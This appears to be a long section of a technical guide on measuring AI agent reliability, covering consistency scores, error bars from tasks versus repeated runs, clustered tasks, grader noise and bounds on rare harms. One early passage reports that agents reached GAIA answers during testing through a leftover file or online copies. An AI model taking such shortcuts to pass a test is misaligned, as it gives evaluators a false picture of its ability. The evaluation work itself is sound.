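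Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* currently lists 15 agents, with accuracy from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. The most accurate agent ranks third in reliability. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are no more reliable than the models they replaced.

Raw reliability and accuracy scores should be compared with care, because reliability has less room to improve. Robustness makes up a third of the overall reliability score, and every agent already scores at least 0.84 on it. The most reliable agent has closed 58% of the distance between the lowest reliability score and a perfect one, while the equivalent figure for accuracy is 76%. Reliability still lags accuracy on this scale, but by less than in the raw scores.

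The consistency score for each task is now (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of successful runs. With five runs, five successes or five failures score 1, four successes score 0.36 and three score 0.04. An earlier version gave every task with mixed results a score of 0 because of a mistake in the variance formula, which four outside readers independently pointed out. The new score still depends on the number of runs. An agent that succeeds half the time should score 0, but with five runs it will average 0.2.

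The Princeton team also found that agents could reach GAIA's answers during the test, through a file left in their working directory or copies of the benchmark online, and blocked both for the final results. The study is still limited by its use of one scaffold per benchmark, and the team acknowledges that temperature 0 may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings people use.

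*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) uses many of the Princeton measures but rejects a combined score. It recommends setting a minimum for each measure before testing begins, much like the separate limits for each class of harm described earlier.

### Same outcome, different actions

Two runs can end with the same verdict after quite different actions. All 15 agents in the Princeton tracker score higher for using a similar mix of actions in each run than for using them in a similar order. The top-ranked agent scores 0.87 for mix and 0.78 for order. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that agents reliably choose the same kinds of action but vary in when they take them. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because matching the order of actions also means matching the mix, but not vice versa.

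In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) examined the choice of tools separately from the arguments passed to them. Six models did 19 office tasks ten times each, for a total of 1,140 runs. The tools always gave the same response to the same request, so the differences between repeated runs came from the models.

Tool-sequence similarity is 1 − d/n, where d is the number of edits needed to turn one run's list of tools into the other's and n is the length of the longer list. In the broken-lamp example from the opening section, run A looks up the order, lists the items, reads the policy and issues a refund. Run B looks up the order, reads the policy, issues a refund and marks the order as returned. Turning A into B takes two edits, removing the item listing and adding the return step, so the similarity is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5.

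Argument consistency compares the details of the calls that two runs make at the same step. It is the number of details the calls share, divided by the number of distinct details across both. If both runs refund order A173, but one pays $40 and the other $300, the calls share one of three distinct details and score 0.33.

Tool-sequence similarity averaged 0.87, and argument consistency averaged 0.69. The argument score also reflects some differences in sequence, because two calls to different tools at the same step score zero.

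When a model used very similar tool sequences across runs of a task, 90.2% of the runs were correct, compared with 61.2% when the sequences varied more. Argument consistency had no clear relationship with correctness, and Yagubyan calls differences in arguments benign. Differences in the wording of a search query may be benign, but with a refund agent, a single different argument can turn a correct refund into a $260 overpayment, even when the tool sequences are identical. The link between sequences and correctness is also partly a result of the grading, which fails any run that skips a required tool, because skipping a tool also changes the sequence.

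In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared the orders that medical agents placed in a simulated patient-record system. They ran two small open models on 50 tasks, five times at each of two temperatures, for 1,000 runs in total. At a temperature of 0.7, Llama-3.1-8B placed at least one order on 43 of the tasks, and on all 43 its orders differed between runs. On 26 tasks it placed an order in some runs and none in others. On 28 it changed the medical content of its orders between runs, such as the test, the recorded value or the dose.

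For 22 of those 43 tasks, the benchmark gave all five runs the same verdict, almost always a failure. Across both models and temperatures, the orders differed but the verdict did not in 38 cases. In 36 of them every run failed. In the other two every run passed, and the orders differed only in the wording of a label. Agents in this study therefore sometimes failed the same task in different ways, but no agent passed a task every time with materially different orders. Larger models might behave more consistently.

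If the refund agent refused the lamp refund in three runs, paid $300 in a fourth and sent the money to a stranger in a fifth, a pass/fail check would likewise record five identical failures. This is another reason to grade each run by its worst action.

More runs make it more likely that testers will see at least one difference, so those who report how often actions differ should choose a measure that doesn't depend on the number of runs. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore also report the share of pairs of runs that differ, which was 78% for Llama-3.1-8B at a temperature of 0.7 and 33% at 0.05.

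### Consistent failures and rare harms

Outcome consistency means little without the success rate, because an agent that always fails is also consistent. The least accurate agent in the Princeton tracker solves 16.7% of its tasks and scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, while an agent that solves 79.1% scores 0.81. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage analysis, one agent failed all three attempts at each of 18 tasks. A faulty answer key can also produce consistent failure, because a correct agent will then fail every time.

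A high pass^k rules out constant failure, but it is a poor measure of rare harm. Suppose a run counts as a success if it contains no harmful event. An agent that does harm in one run in 10,000 on every task has a pass^10 of 99.9%, and one that does harm in one run in a million has a pass^10 of 99.999%. Over a million runs a month, the first agent would do harm in about 100 runs and the second in about one.

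The shop's test would rarely distinguish these agents because, as the opening section showed, even the more dangerous one would probably complete all 3,000 runs without doing harm. The estimated pass^10 would then be 100% for both. Choosing another k wouldn't help, because every estimate would come from the same 3,000 harmless runs.

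## Calculating error bars from tasks and repeated runs

The refund test is too small to distinguish between two low rates of harm, but it can measure a common outcome, such as the success rate, fairly precisely. The size of the error bar depends on whether testers calculate it from 3,000 runs or 300 tasks. Many published scores have no error bar. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a review of more than 400 benchmark papers in which only 16% reported any statistics.

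### The variance of a mean score

Suppose the refund agent succeeds in 60% of runs overall, and let pᵢ be its true success rate on task i. The outcome of one run of that task has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so the average of n independent runs has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/n. Let the within-task variance W be the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over all the tasks customers might bring. With n runs per task, W adds only W/n to the variance of a task's average score.

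Tasks also differ in difficulty. Let B be the between-task variance, which is the variance of pᵢ from one task to the next. A tester who knew every pᵢ exactly would still get a different average from a different set of tasks. The two kinds of variation add up, so the observed success rate on a randomly drawn task has variance B + W/n. Averaging over M independently drawn tasks divides this by M:

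Var(mean score) = (B + W/n) / M

The standard error is the square root. For yes/no outcomes, B and W always add up to p(1 − p), where p is the overall rate. At 60% success that is 0.24, so if B is 0.12, W is 0.12 too. With 300 tasks run ten times each, the variance is (0.12 + 0.012)/300 = 0.00044 and the standard error is 2.1 percentage points. The same 3,000 runs give a smaller error when they cover more tasks:

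| Tasks | Runs per task | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 10 | 2.1 points |
| 600 | 5 | 1.5 points |
| 1,500 | 2 | 1.1 points |
| 3,000 | 1 | 0.9 points |

A tester who treats ten runs of each of 300 tasks as 3,000 independent runs will calculate a standard error of √(0.24/3,000), or 0.9 points. The 95% interval would then be 58.2% to 61.8%, instead of the correct 55.9% to 64.1%.

The 0.9-point standard error is also wrong for someone who cares only about these 300 tasks. Differences in difficulty between tasks then add no random error, so the standard error is √(0.12/3,000), or 0.6 points. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured both mistakes by running 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, five times with each of two prompts. For the typical model, the pooled interval was about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the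 correct width for the fixed 99. With correct intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs on the leaderboard were too close to separate.

Testers can calculate the correct standard error without knowing B and W. They average the ten runs of each task, take the standard deviation of the 300 averages and divide it by √300. To estimate W, they average n/(n − 1) × p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ) across tasks, where p̂ᵢ is the observed rate on task i. They then subtract W/n from the variance of the 300 averages to estimate B. Estimating B and W separately requires at least two runs per task.

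Milletarì and Kundu built their November 2026 framework on this decomposition. In one simulation, they drew 20 tasks with success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1 and ran each task 20 times. The standard error was 7.3 percentage points when they grouped the runs by task and 2.5 when they pooled them. Running the same 20 tasks more times kept shrinking the pooled standard error, even though the test still covered only 20 tasks.

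The recipe also works for pass^k. Testers calculate the unbiased estimate for each task, then divide the standard deviation of those estimates by the square root of the number of tasks. For a fixed suite, Milletarì and Kundu derive the exact chance variation in one task's estimate:

Var = Σᵣ [C(k, r) C(n − k, k − r) / C(n, k)] × (p²ᵏ⁻ʳ − p²ᵏ)

The fraction is the probability that two random groups of k runs, both chosen from the same n runs, share exactly r runs. The sum goes from r = 1 to k. For a task with an 80% success rate, ten runs and k = 8, the standard deviation is 30 points. Averaging over 300 such tasks reduces the standard error to 1.7 points.

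### Effective sample size and the value of repeats

The intraclass correlation, ρ = B/(B + W), measures how alike repeated runs of one task are. It is 0 if every task has the same success rate and 1 if each task always ends the same way. The design effect, a term from survey sampling, is the factor by which the grouping of runs inflates the variance:

design effect = 1 + (n − 1)ρ

For the refund agent, ρ is 0.5, so with ten runs per task the design effect is 5.5. Dividing the 3,000 runs by 5.5 gives an effective sample size of 545, so the test gives as much information about new tasks as 545 independent runs would.

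With 300 tasks run once each, the standard error would be 2.8 points. Ten runs per task would reduce it to 2.1, and no number of repeats could bring it below 2.0. Repeats can divide the variance of the average score by at most 1 + W/B, where W is the variance between runs of the same task and B is the variance between tasks. In the programming study by Zhou and colleagues, the median of this limit was 1.34, so repeats could narrow the typical model's interval by at most 14%. About 80% of problems had the same result in all five runs, which left little run-to-run variation to average out.

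Repeated runs may help more in testing agents than they did in the programming study, which used a fairly low temperature of 0.3 and only single answers without tools. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) ran five agents five times each on 108 long professional tasks. Depending on the agent, between 18% and 46% of the tasks moved between pass, partial and fail across runs.

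Cost matters too, because someone has to write and check each new task. If a task costs c_t to write and a run costs c_r, the best number of runs per task is

n* = √[(W/B) × (c_t/c_r)]

For the refund agent, W/B is 1, so ten runs per task is best if writing a task costs as much as 100 runs, and two is best if it costs as much as four runs. Small departures from the optimum barely change the standard error. At the higher writing cost, the budget for 300 tasks at ten runs each would also cover about 254 tasks at 30 runs each, and the standard error would rise only from 2.1 to 2.2 points.

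Repeated runs are also useful when testers care about the fixed suite itself or want to measure consistency. Even testers who plan to use all their runs on new tasks should first do a pilot with two or three runs per task, because one run per task can't separate B from W.

Lowering the temperature doesn't remove the limit. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers true/false questions on which a model's chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1. At temperature 1, B is 1/12 and W is 1/6. At temperature 0, the model always gives the same answer to a given question, so W falls to 0 but B rises to 1/4. The total variance for a single run is still 1/4, but repeated runs can no longer reduce any of it.

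### Tasks that share a source

The formulas so far assume that the testers drew the 300 tasks independently. Suppose instead that they wrote 30 templates and made ten tasks from each. If half of the between-task variance lies between templates, the variance is

0.06/30 + 0.06/300 + 0.12/3,000 = 0.00224

and the standard error is 4.7 points, more than twice the earlier figure. The effective sample size falls to 107.

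Groups of related tasks are called clusters, and clustered standard errors allow for them. The version that Miller recommends is, in the notation used here,

SE = (1/M) × √[ Σ_c ( Σ_{i in c} (p̂ᵢ − p̄) )² ]

where p̄ is the mean score. The deviations of the tasks in cluster c are added together before squaring. If all ten tasks from a template go badly, their deviations reinforce each other, and if the results are unrelated, they mostly cancel. On a reading test with several questions per passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

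Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested how much the number of templates matters when drawing 100 school mathematics problems. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten problems each. In the ten-template design, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time.

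Tasks from the same code repository are much less alike. In SWE-bench Verified, the repository a task comes from accounts for about 3% of the variance in a typical agent's results. Even this small similarity reduces precision when many tasks share a repository: 40 tasks from two repositories gave only about as much precision as 26 tasks drawn at random.

Clustered methods are unreliable when there are few clusters. Qiu calculated 95% confidence intervals by resampling whole templates or repositories. These intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% with two repositories and never with one. One repository contains no information about how repositories differ, so the tester has to get it elsewhere. Qiu estimated ρ from other problems or from earlier agents' public results and multiplied the ordinary interval by √(1 + (v − 1)ρ), where v is the number of tasks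 per source. In the clustered designs, the widened intervals contained the true value 93% to 98% of the time. The correction did not work for pass@16, where the figure was 76% with ten templates.

A simulated customer can cause the same problem. If one language model plays every customer, its tendencies affect all 3,000 runs, and the shop can't calculate from those runs how much the score would change with a different simulator. It would have to repeat part of the test with another simulator to find out.

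### Comparing two agents

When two versions of an agent run on the same tasks, testers should subtract their scores task by task and calculate the error of the differences. Hard tasks tend to be hard for both versions, so much of the between-task variance cancels. If C is the covariance between the two versions' task success rates, the variance of the difference in mean scores is

[ B₁ + B₂ − 2C + (W₁ + W₂)/n ] / M

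Suppose both versions of the refund agent have B and W of 0.12, and their success rates across tasks have a correlation of 0.8. With 300 tasks the standard errors are:

| Runs per task | One agent's score | Difference, ignoring the pairing | Difference, paired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 points | 4.0 points | 3.1 points |
| 10 | 2.1 points | 3.0 points | 1.5 points |

Repeated runs reduce the error of a paired difference proportionally more than that of a single score, because most of the variance left after subtracting the paired scores is run-to-run noise. Ten runs per task halve the error of the difference.

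The number of tasks needed to detect a difference of δ, with a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting it, is 7.84 times the bracketed quantity, divided by δ². To detect a three-point difference, the shop would need about 630 tasks with ten runs each or 2,500 with one. This formula accounts for chance in which tasks the testers wrote, unlike the KTH study's formula for repeated passes. In an example with no run-to-run noise and a correlation of 0.5, Miller calculates that detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions. The example uses a variance of 1/9, but its assumptions give 1/12, so about 727 questions would be enough.

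Checking whether two separate intervals overlap is a poor substitute for a paired test. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends declaring a difference only when the intervals don't overlap. With ten runs per task, the two versions of the refund agent would have to differ by 8.2 points to meet that rule, whereas an observed gap of about three points can be enough for a paired test.

Even when a paper publishes paired standard errors, readers need to check which sources of variation they cover. Milletarì and Kundu compared a model before and after extra training on about 100 tasks in each of five business areas. On banking support, its success rate rose from 47.9% to 62.4%, and they report a standard error of 1.2 points for the difference. In all five areas, the published errors match what run-to-run noise alone would produce with 20 runs per task, so they seem to describe the specific tasks tested.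 The standard error for new banking tasks would be larger, since the trained model did better on 69 of the 104 tasks and worse on 28.

Differences on a single task are much harder to establish. Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, ran coding agents 20 times on original code and 20 times on rewritten code that behaved identically. With 20 runs of each, a difference on one task had to reach about 25 points to be distinguishable from chance. Only 14 of 432 comparisons reached that level, fewer than the roughly 22 expected by chance at a 5% error rate. Averages over the whole task set were precise enough to show drops of up to 6.7 points.

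### When more tasks don't settle a ranking

Adding tasks reduces the error only if tasks are the source of the uncertainty. Hardy, Azam and colleagues examined this in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (October 2026), using about 30,000 runs from 22 agent benchmarks. They measured reliability as the share of variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between the things being ranked. Reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for rankings of complete agents, each a fixed model in a fixed scaffold, but for rankings of the underlying models it ranged from 0.15 to 0.84, depending on the benchmark.

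The difference arises because some models do better in some scaffolds than in others. Write V_m for the variance between models, V_ms for the variance due to these particular pairings, and s for the number of scaffolds tested. With unlimited tasks, the reliability of a model ranking approaches

V_m / (V_m + V_ms/s)

If the two variances are equal, reliability cannot exceed 0.67 with two scaffolds or 0.91 with ten, however many tasks there are. On the benchmarks that Hardy and colleagues studied, unlimited extra tasks would have raised reliability by at most about 0.10. For ranking models across many kinds of work, they project that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise reliability from 0.44 to 0.75.

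These estimates are rough. The nine benchmarks that make up most of the data had only two or three scaffolds each, and few runs were repeated, so the analysis can't separate run-to-run noise from the effect of a model and scaffold suiting a particular task. This limit applies to the shop if it picks a model from a public leaderboard and puts it into its own scaffold, but not if it tests the exact agent it will release.

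### Noise from the grader

A language-model grader can give different verdicts on the same trajectory, and this variation is included in W unless testers measure it separately. Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured it separately in *MM-ToolSandBox*, using a benchmark of 258 tasks in which agents use tools and images. They ran the whole test three times for each of two models, then, for each model, had the grader score one fixed set of trajectories three times.

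| Model | Standard deviation, whole test repeated | Standard deviation, only grading repeated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.21 points | 0.95 points |
| Kimi 2.6 | 0.70 points | 0.79 points |

Each repeat of the whole test is graded again, so the variance across repeats should be the sum of the agent's variance and the grader's. By that calculation, the grader would account for about 60% of the variance for GPT-5.4. For Kimi 2.6, the grader's estimated variance is larger than the total, which is impossible for the true variances. The grader's share is probably substantial, but three repeats are too few to estimate it reliably.

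Both sources of error are small compared with the error from the choice of tasks. Each model solved about 42% of the tasks, so the standard error when generalizing to new tasks is about 3.1 percentage points. The grader's bias is larger, at ten points. The grader passed 34% of 100 sampled trajectories, while a majority vote of three human experts passed 44%. Averaging repeated verdicts would reduce the grader's noise but not its bias.

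### Which interval to use

The usual 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that averages of many independent results are approximately normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue against using this interval with fewer than a few hundred tasks. In their simulations with 100 independent questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and coverage was worse with fewer questions.

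The bootstrap resamples the observed results many times and uses the range of the resulting averages as the error bar. When tasks have repeated runs, testers must resample whole tasks, because resampling individual runs repeats the pooling mistake. The method can't produce an outcome that isn't in the data, so it fails when every result is the same.

Wilson's interval, from 1927, contains every rate that a simple test would not reject, using the variance implied by each candidate rate instead of the observed one. For m independent outcomes with observed rate p̂ and z = 1.96, its limits are

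[ p̂ + z²/2m ± z√( p̂(1 − p̂)/m + z²/4m² ) ] / (1 + z²/m)

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution of plausible rates before the test, and updates it with the results. With a uniform prior, S successes and F failures give a Beta(S + 1, F + 1) distribution, and the interval covers its middle 95%. The methods can disagree widely for 20 tasks run once each:

| Method | 19 of 20 succeed | All 20 succeed |
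|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 85.4% to 104.6% | 100% to 100% |
| Bootstrap | 85% to 100% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 76.4% to 99.1% | 83.9% to 100% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 76.2% to 98.8% | 83.9% to 99.9% |

Bowyer and colleagues found that the Wilson and Bayesian intervals had close to the right coverage even with few questions. Their main simulations favoured the Bayesian method, because they drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that it assumes. Arawjo also warns against using the bootstrap with fewer than 100 tasks, and his software does not report statistics for fewer than 15 tasks.

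The upper bound of Wilson's interval can be too low when the observed harm rate is near zero. After 3,000 independent runs with no harm, the one-sided 95% upper bound is 0.090%, but an agent with that harm rate would have a 6.7% chance of completing all 3,000 runs without harm, more than the 5% allowed. Safety bounds should use the exact binomial method in the next section.

The Wilson formula also assumes independent outcomes. For repeated or clustered tasks, testers can replace m with the effective sample size or fit a hierarchical Bayesian model. Bowyer and colleagues use one in which each task or cluster has its own success rate, drawn from a Beta distribution around the overall rate. The model estimates the overall rate and the spread around it together, so it pulls the estimated rate for a task with three runs towards the average more than the rate for a task with 30. Zhou and colleagues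 point to HiBayES, a 2025 framework by Luettgau and colleagues that fits hierarchical Bayesian regressions to test results. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), uses generalised linear mixed models, a related family that also estimates how difficult each question is.

These models handle unequal numbers of runs and several levels of clustering at once. Their weakness is that estimates depend heavily on the prior when data are sparse. This happens when estimating the variation between templates from only three templates, so testers should refit the model with other reasonable priors to see whether the interval changes.

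Rare harm is the extreme case, because the intraclass correlation for success does not carry over to it. The harm rate could average 0.1% in several ways:

| How the harm is spread | Intraclass correlation | Effective sample size of 300 tasks × 10 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Every task has a 0.1% harm rate | 0 | 3,000 |
| 1% of tasks have a 10% harm rate, the rest none | 0.10 | About 1,590 |
| 0.1% of tasks always end in harm, the rest never | 1 | 300 |

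If no harm occurs in the test, we can't tell from the results which row applies. A hierarchical model's answer would depend almost entirely on its prior. Without other evidence about how the harm is spread across tasks, a cautious tester would use the 300 tasks as the sample size instead of the 3,000 runs.

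## Working out how many runs are needed to bound a rare harm

Safety tests often find no harmful runs. According to *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), 2,000 runs of a model typically produce no failure, so its developers cannot tell how rare failures are or whether extra training made them rarer. A test with no failures still rules out high harm rates, and testers can calculate in advance which rates a given number of runs could rule out.

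### The bound after a clean test

Suppose each run has the same probability p of harm and the runs are independent. All n runs are then clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence bound U is the rate at which a clean test would have exactly a 5% chance:

(1 − U)ⁿ = 0.05, so U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996, so U is close to 3/n when n is large. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. After 10 clean runs, it gives 30%, while the exact bound is 25.9%. After 100 clean runs, it gives 3%, while the exact bound is 2.95%.

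To find how many clean runs would bring the bound down to a chosen rate p, testers calculate ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) and round up.

| Harm rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Harmful runs per million at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 1 |

The last row is three months of the shop's real traffic. A 99% bound would take about 54% more runs in every row.

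The rule of three gives an upper bound on the rate of harm, not an estimate of it. Drug regulators also use the rule when a trial produces no cases of a side effect, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the result can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. For an agent with 3,000 clean runs, the bound is one harmful run in 1,000, but the true rate might be one in 1,100 or one in a billion.

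### When some runs are harmful

The same reasoning works after k harms. The bound is now the rate at which k or fewer harms would have a 5% chance:

Σᵢ C(n, i) Uⁱ (1 − U)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, with i running from 0 to k

This is the exact binomial bound, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. It has no simple solution for k above zero, but any statistics package will solve it. The last column of the table gives the chance that an agent with a true harm rate of one in 100,000 would pass a test that allows that many harms.

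| Harms | Bound after 3,000 runs | Runs needed for a bound of 1 in 10,000 | Chance that the safer agent passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 29,956 | 74% |
| 1 | 0.16% | About 47,400 | 92% |
| 2 | 0.21% | About 63,000 | 97% |
| 5 | 0.35% | About 105,100 | Over 99% |

A test that allows no harms needs the fewest runs, but it often rejects agents whose harm rate is below the limit. The agent in the last column has a harm rate one-tenth of the limit and would still fail 26% of the time. Allowing one harm reduces its chance of failing to 8%.

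Testers have to choose the number of allowed harms beforehand. Suppose they plan 29,956 runs, see one harm and extend the test to 47,400 runs in the hope of seeing no more. An agent whose harm rate is exactly at the limit would then have two ways to pass, and its total chance of passing would be 7.6% instead of 5%. The next section covers rules that let testers look at results early without this problem.

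Measuring a rare rate takes far more runs than bounding it. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report on self-driving cars, Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a rate to within 20% takes about 96 failures. If the refund agent did harm in one run in 10,000, the shop would need about 960,000 runs to see that many.

### What the refund test supports

Suppose all 3,000 runs of the refund agent finish without harm. The upper bound on the harm rate then depends on how similar repeated runs of the same task are, because that similarity determines the effective sample size.

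| Assumption about the ten runs of each task | Effective runs | Upper bound | Harmful runs a month at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3,000 | 0.10% | About 1,000 |
| Intraclass correlation of 0.5 | 545 | About 0.55% | About 5,500 |
| Always the same outcome | 300 | 0.99% | About 9,900 |

All three bounds are well above the shop's limit of one in 10,000.

The middle row is an approximation. Kaur (2026) warns in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that the exact bound applies to a whole number of independent trials, not to an effective sample size. She recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the harm rate vary from task to task. With a correlation of 0.5, that model gives a bound of about 0.34%. If the harm instead comes from a few tasks that each go wrong half the time, the bound is about 0.50%. The approximation is therefore conservative here, but only the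 0.99% bound holds no matter how similar the repeated runs are. To reach a bound of one in 10,000 on the same terms, the shop would need to run 29,956 different tasks once each.

Published figures can also mix up tasks and runs. Kaur cites Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful responses on four of 328 prompts. Testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful ones. A reader can calculate a 95% interval for the share of prompts that produced a harmful response (0.33% to 3.09%) but not for the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

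The bound also assumes that the grader detects every harm. If it detects only 90% of them, testers should divide the bound by 0.9. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 then takes about 33,300 runs.

### Choosing the target rate

The target rate should depend on how often people will use the agent and how much harm they can accept, not on how many test runs the budget allows. The simplest way to set it is to divide the number of harms the shop could accept in a month by the number of runs in a month. At a million runs a month, if the average overpayment is $200 and the shop can absorb $2,000 a month, it can accept ten overpayments, or one in 100,000 runs. If it can accept one leaked address a month, the target for leaks is one in a million runs.

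For the worst harms, the shop may prefer to limit the chance that any occur. With N runs at a harm rate of p, that chance is about 1 − e^(−Np). Keeping it at 10% over a year of 12 million runs requires a rate of about one in 114 million. Testing directly for that rate would take 341 million runs without a harm, or 28 years of traffic.

Aviation engineers use the same arithmetic. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours for critical aircraft systems. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure for each critical system, and an aircraft has many of these systems.

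Another possible target is the error rate of people doing the same job. American drivers had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock calculate that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years. More common errors require far fewer runs. If the shop's staff overpay one customer in 2,000, 5,990 clean runs would be enough to show, at the same confidence level, that the agent overpays less often.

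When the shop sets separate limits for mild, moderate and irreversible harm, the strictest limit determines how many runs the test needs. If that is the 0.01% limit for irreversible harm, the same 29,956 runs can test all three limits, and the agent can cause some mild and moderate harms and still meet the looser ones.

### Longer trajectories

The number of runs needed depends on the target rate per run, not on run length, so the total number of steps grows in proportion to run length. For example, 29,956 runs take about 1.5 million steps at 50 steps per run and about 15 million at 500.

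Computation can grow faster than the number of steps, because each step sends the whole context to the model again. If every step adds the same amount of text, a run that is ten times as long makes the model process almost 100 times as much text in total. Servers can avoid most of that work by reusing stored results from earlier steps, but the runs still take time. If a 50-step run takes five minutes, 29,956 of them would take 104 days one after another, or about a day on 100 copies of the environment. The same number of 500-step runs at the same pace would take more than ten days on those 100 copies.

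A longer run may also do more work, which can change the target. Suppose the shop redesigns the agent to serve ten customers in one 500-step run. It would make 100,000 runs a month instead of a million, so 100 harmful runs a month would be a rate of one in 1,000. Ruling out that rate takes 2,995 runs, which brings the test back to about 1.5 million steps. But a harmful run could now affect ten customers instead of one, which might be a reason to keep the stricter target.

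### When a clean test is informative

A bound gives the rates that a test rules out, but someone deciding on a release may want to know how far a clean result should change their mind. Kaur treats this as a choice between two hypotheses. Under one, the agent has an elevated harm rate p, and under the other it has an acceptable rate rp, where r is usually one half. After n clean runs, the odds that the rate is elevated are multiplied by

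Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]ⁿ

After 3,000 clean runs, Λ is 0.86 if the elevated rate is one in 10,000. A team that began at even odds would still think it 46% likely that its agent had the elevated rate. If the elevated rate is one in 1,000, the same runs give a Λ of 0.22, and the probability falls to 18%.

How small Λ has to be depends on the cost of a mistake. Let L be the cost of releasing an unsafe agent divided by the cost of delaying a safe one, and let O be the odds before the test that the rate is elevated. Releasing has the lower expected cost when Λ is at or below the evidence threshold

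τ = 1/(L × O)

If releasing an unsafe agent is 100 times as costly as an unnecessary delay and the odds start even, τ is 0.01, so the test must cut the odds by a factor of 100. With r at one half, that and two weaker standards require these numbers of clean runs:

| Elevated harm rate | Odds fall 2-fold | Odds fall 10-fold | Odds fall 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
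| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

Kaur uses these numbers to argue against two common views: that a clean benchmark result shows a model is safe, and that it shows nothing. Of eight widely used test suites, seven have more than the 299 prompts needed to rule out a 1% harm rate with 95% confidence. The largest has 2,100 prompts, which is too few to rule out a 0.1% harm rate with the same confidence.

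She then asks what the largest feasible test could achieve. For a maximum of N independent runs, a clean result meets the threshold only if the elevated rate is above about

−ln(τ) / [N(1 − r)]

With 100,000 runs and a twofold change in the odds, the boundary is 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, or about one in 72,000. Kaur concludes that for rarer harms, developers should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence. But a twofold change is a weak standard. Requiring a 100-fold change raises the boundary to about one in 11,000 with 100,000 runs, and to about one in 330 with the 3,000 runs the shop can afford.

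These boundaries apply when the two rates being compared differ by only a factor of two. If the elevated rate is instead compared with a rate near zero, half as many clean runs are enough. The choice of rates also affects how to interpret a single harm. At rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the expected number of harms in 3,000 runs is 3 and 1.5, so seeing exactly one is evidence for the lower rate. If both rates are far below one in 3,000, one harm is evidence for the higher rate, and it is stronger evidence than a clean result would be for the lower rate.

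A test gives much more evidence per run if safe and unsafe agents behave very differently in it. Suppose the shop is worried that its agent will pay twice when a payment confirmation times out, and that a careless agent does this after 20% of timeouts and a careful one after 1%. Twenty forced timeouts without a double payment would then cut the odds that the agent is careless by a factor of about 70. That evidence concerns only one fault, and testers need to know how often the test catches an agent that has it. Kaur recommends measuring this on a reference model known to have the problem. Laboratories often build such models but rarely publish the results. The shop could use an old version of its agent that did pay twice.

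Kaur assumes her harm rates, so the audit covers only the size of the suites, not the safety of any model. Her calculations need the number of harms and the number of independent trials, which few developers report. In nine public disclosures from AI developers, she found only one result that gave both numbers exactly for a yes/no harm.

### The limits of testing alone

Littlewood and Strigini had reached a similar conclusion about ordinary software in 1993. They considered a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing, and an observer with no strong opinion about its failure rate. The observer's probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is

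t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for a given time without failure has an even chance of running that long again without failure. Showing an even chance of a billion failure-free hours therefore requires observing a billion failure-free hours first.

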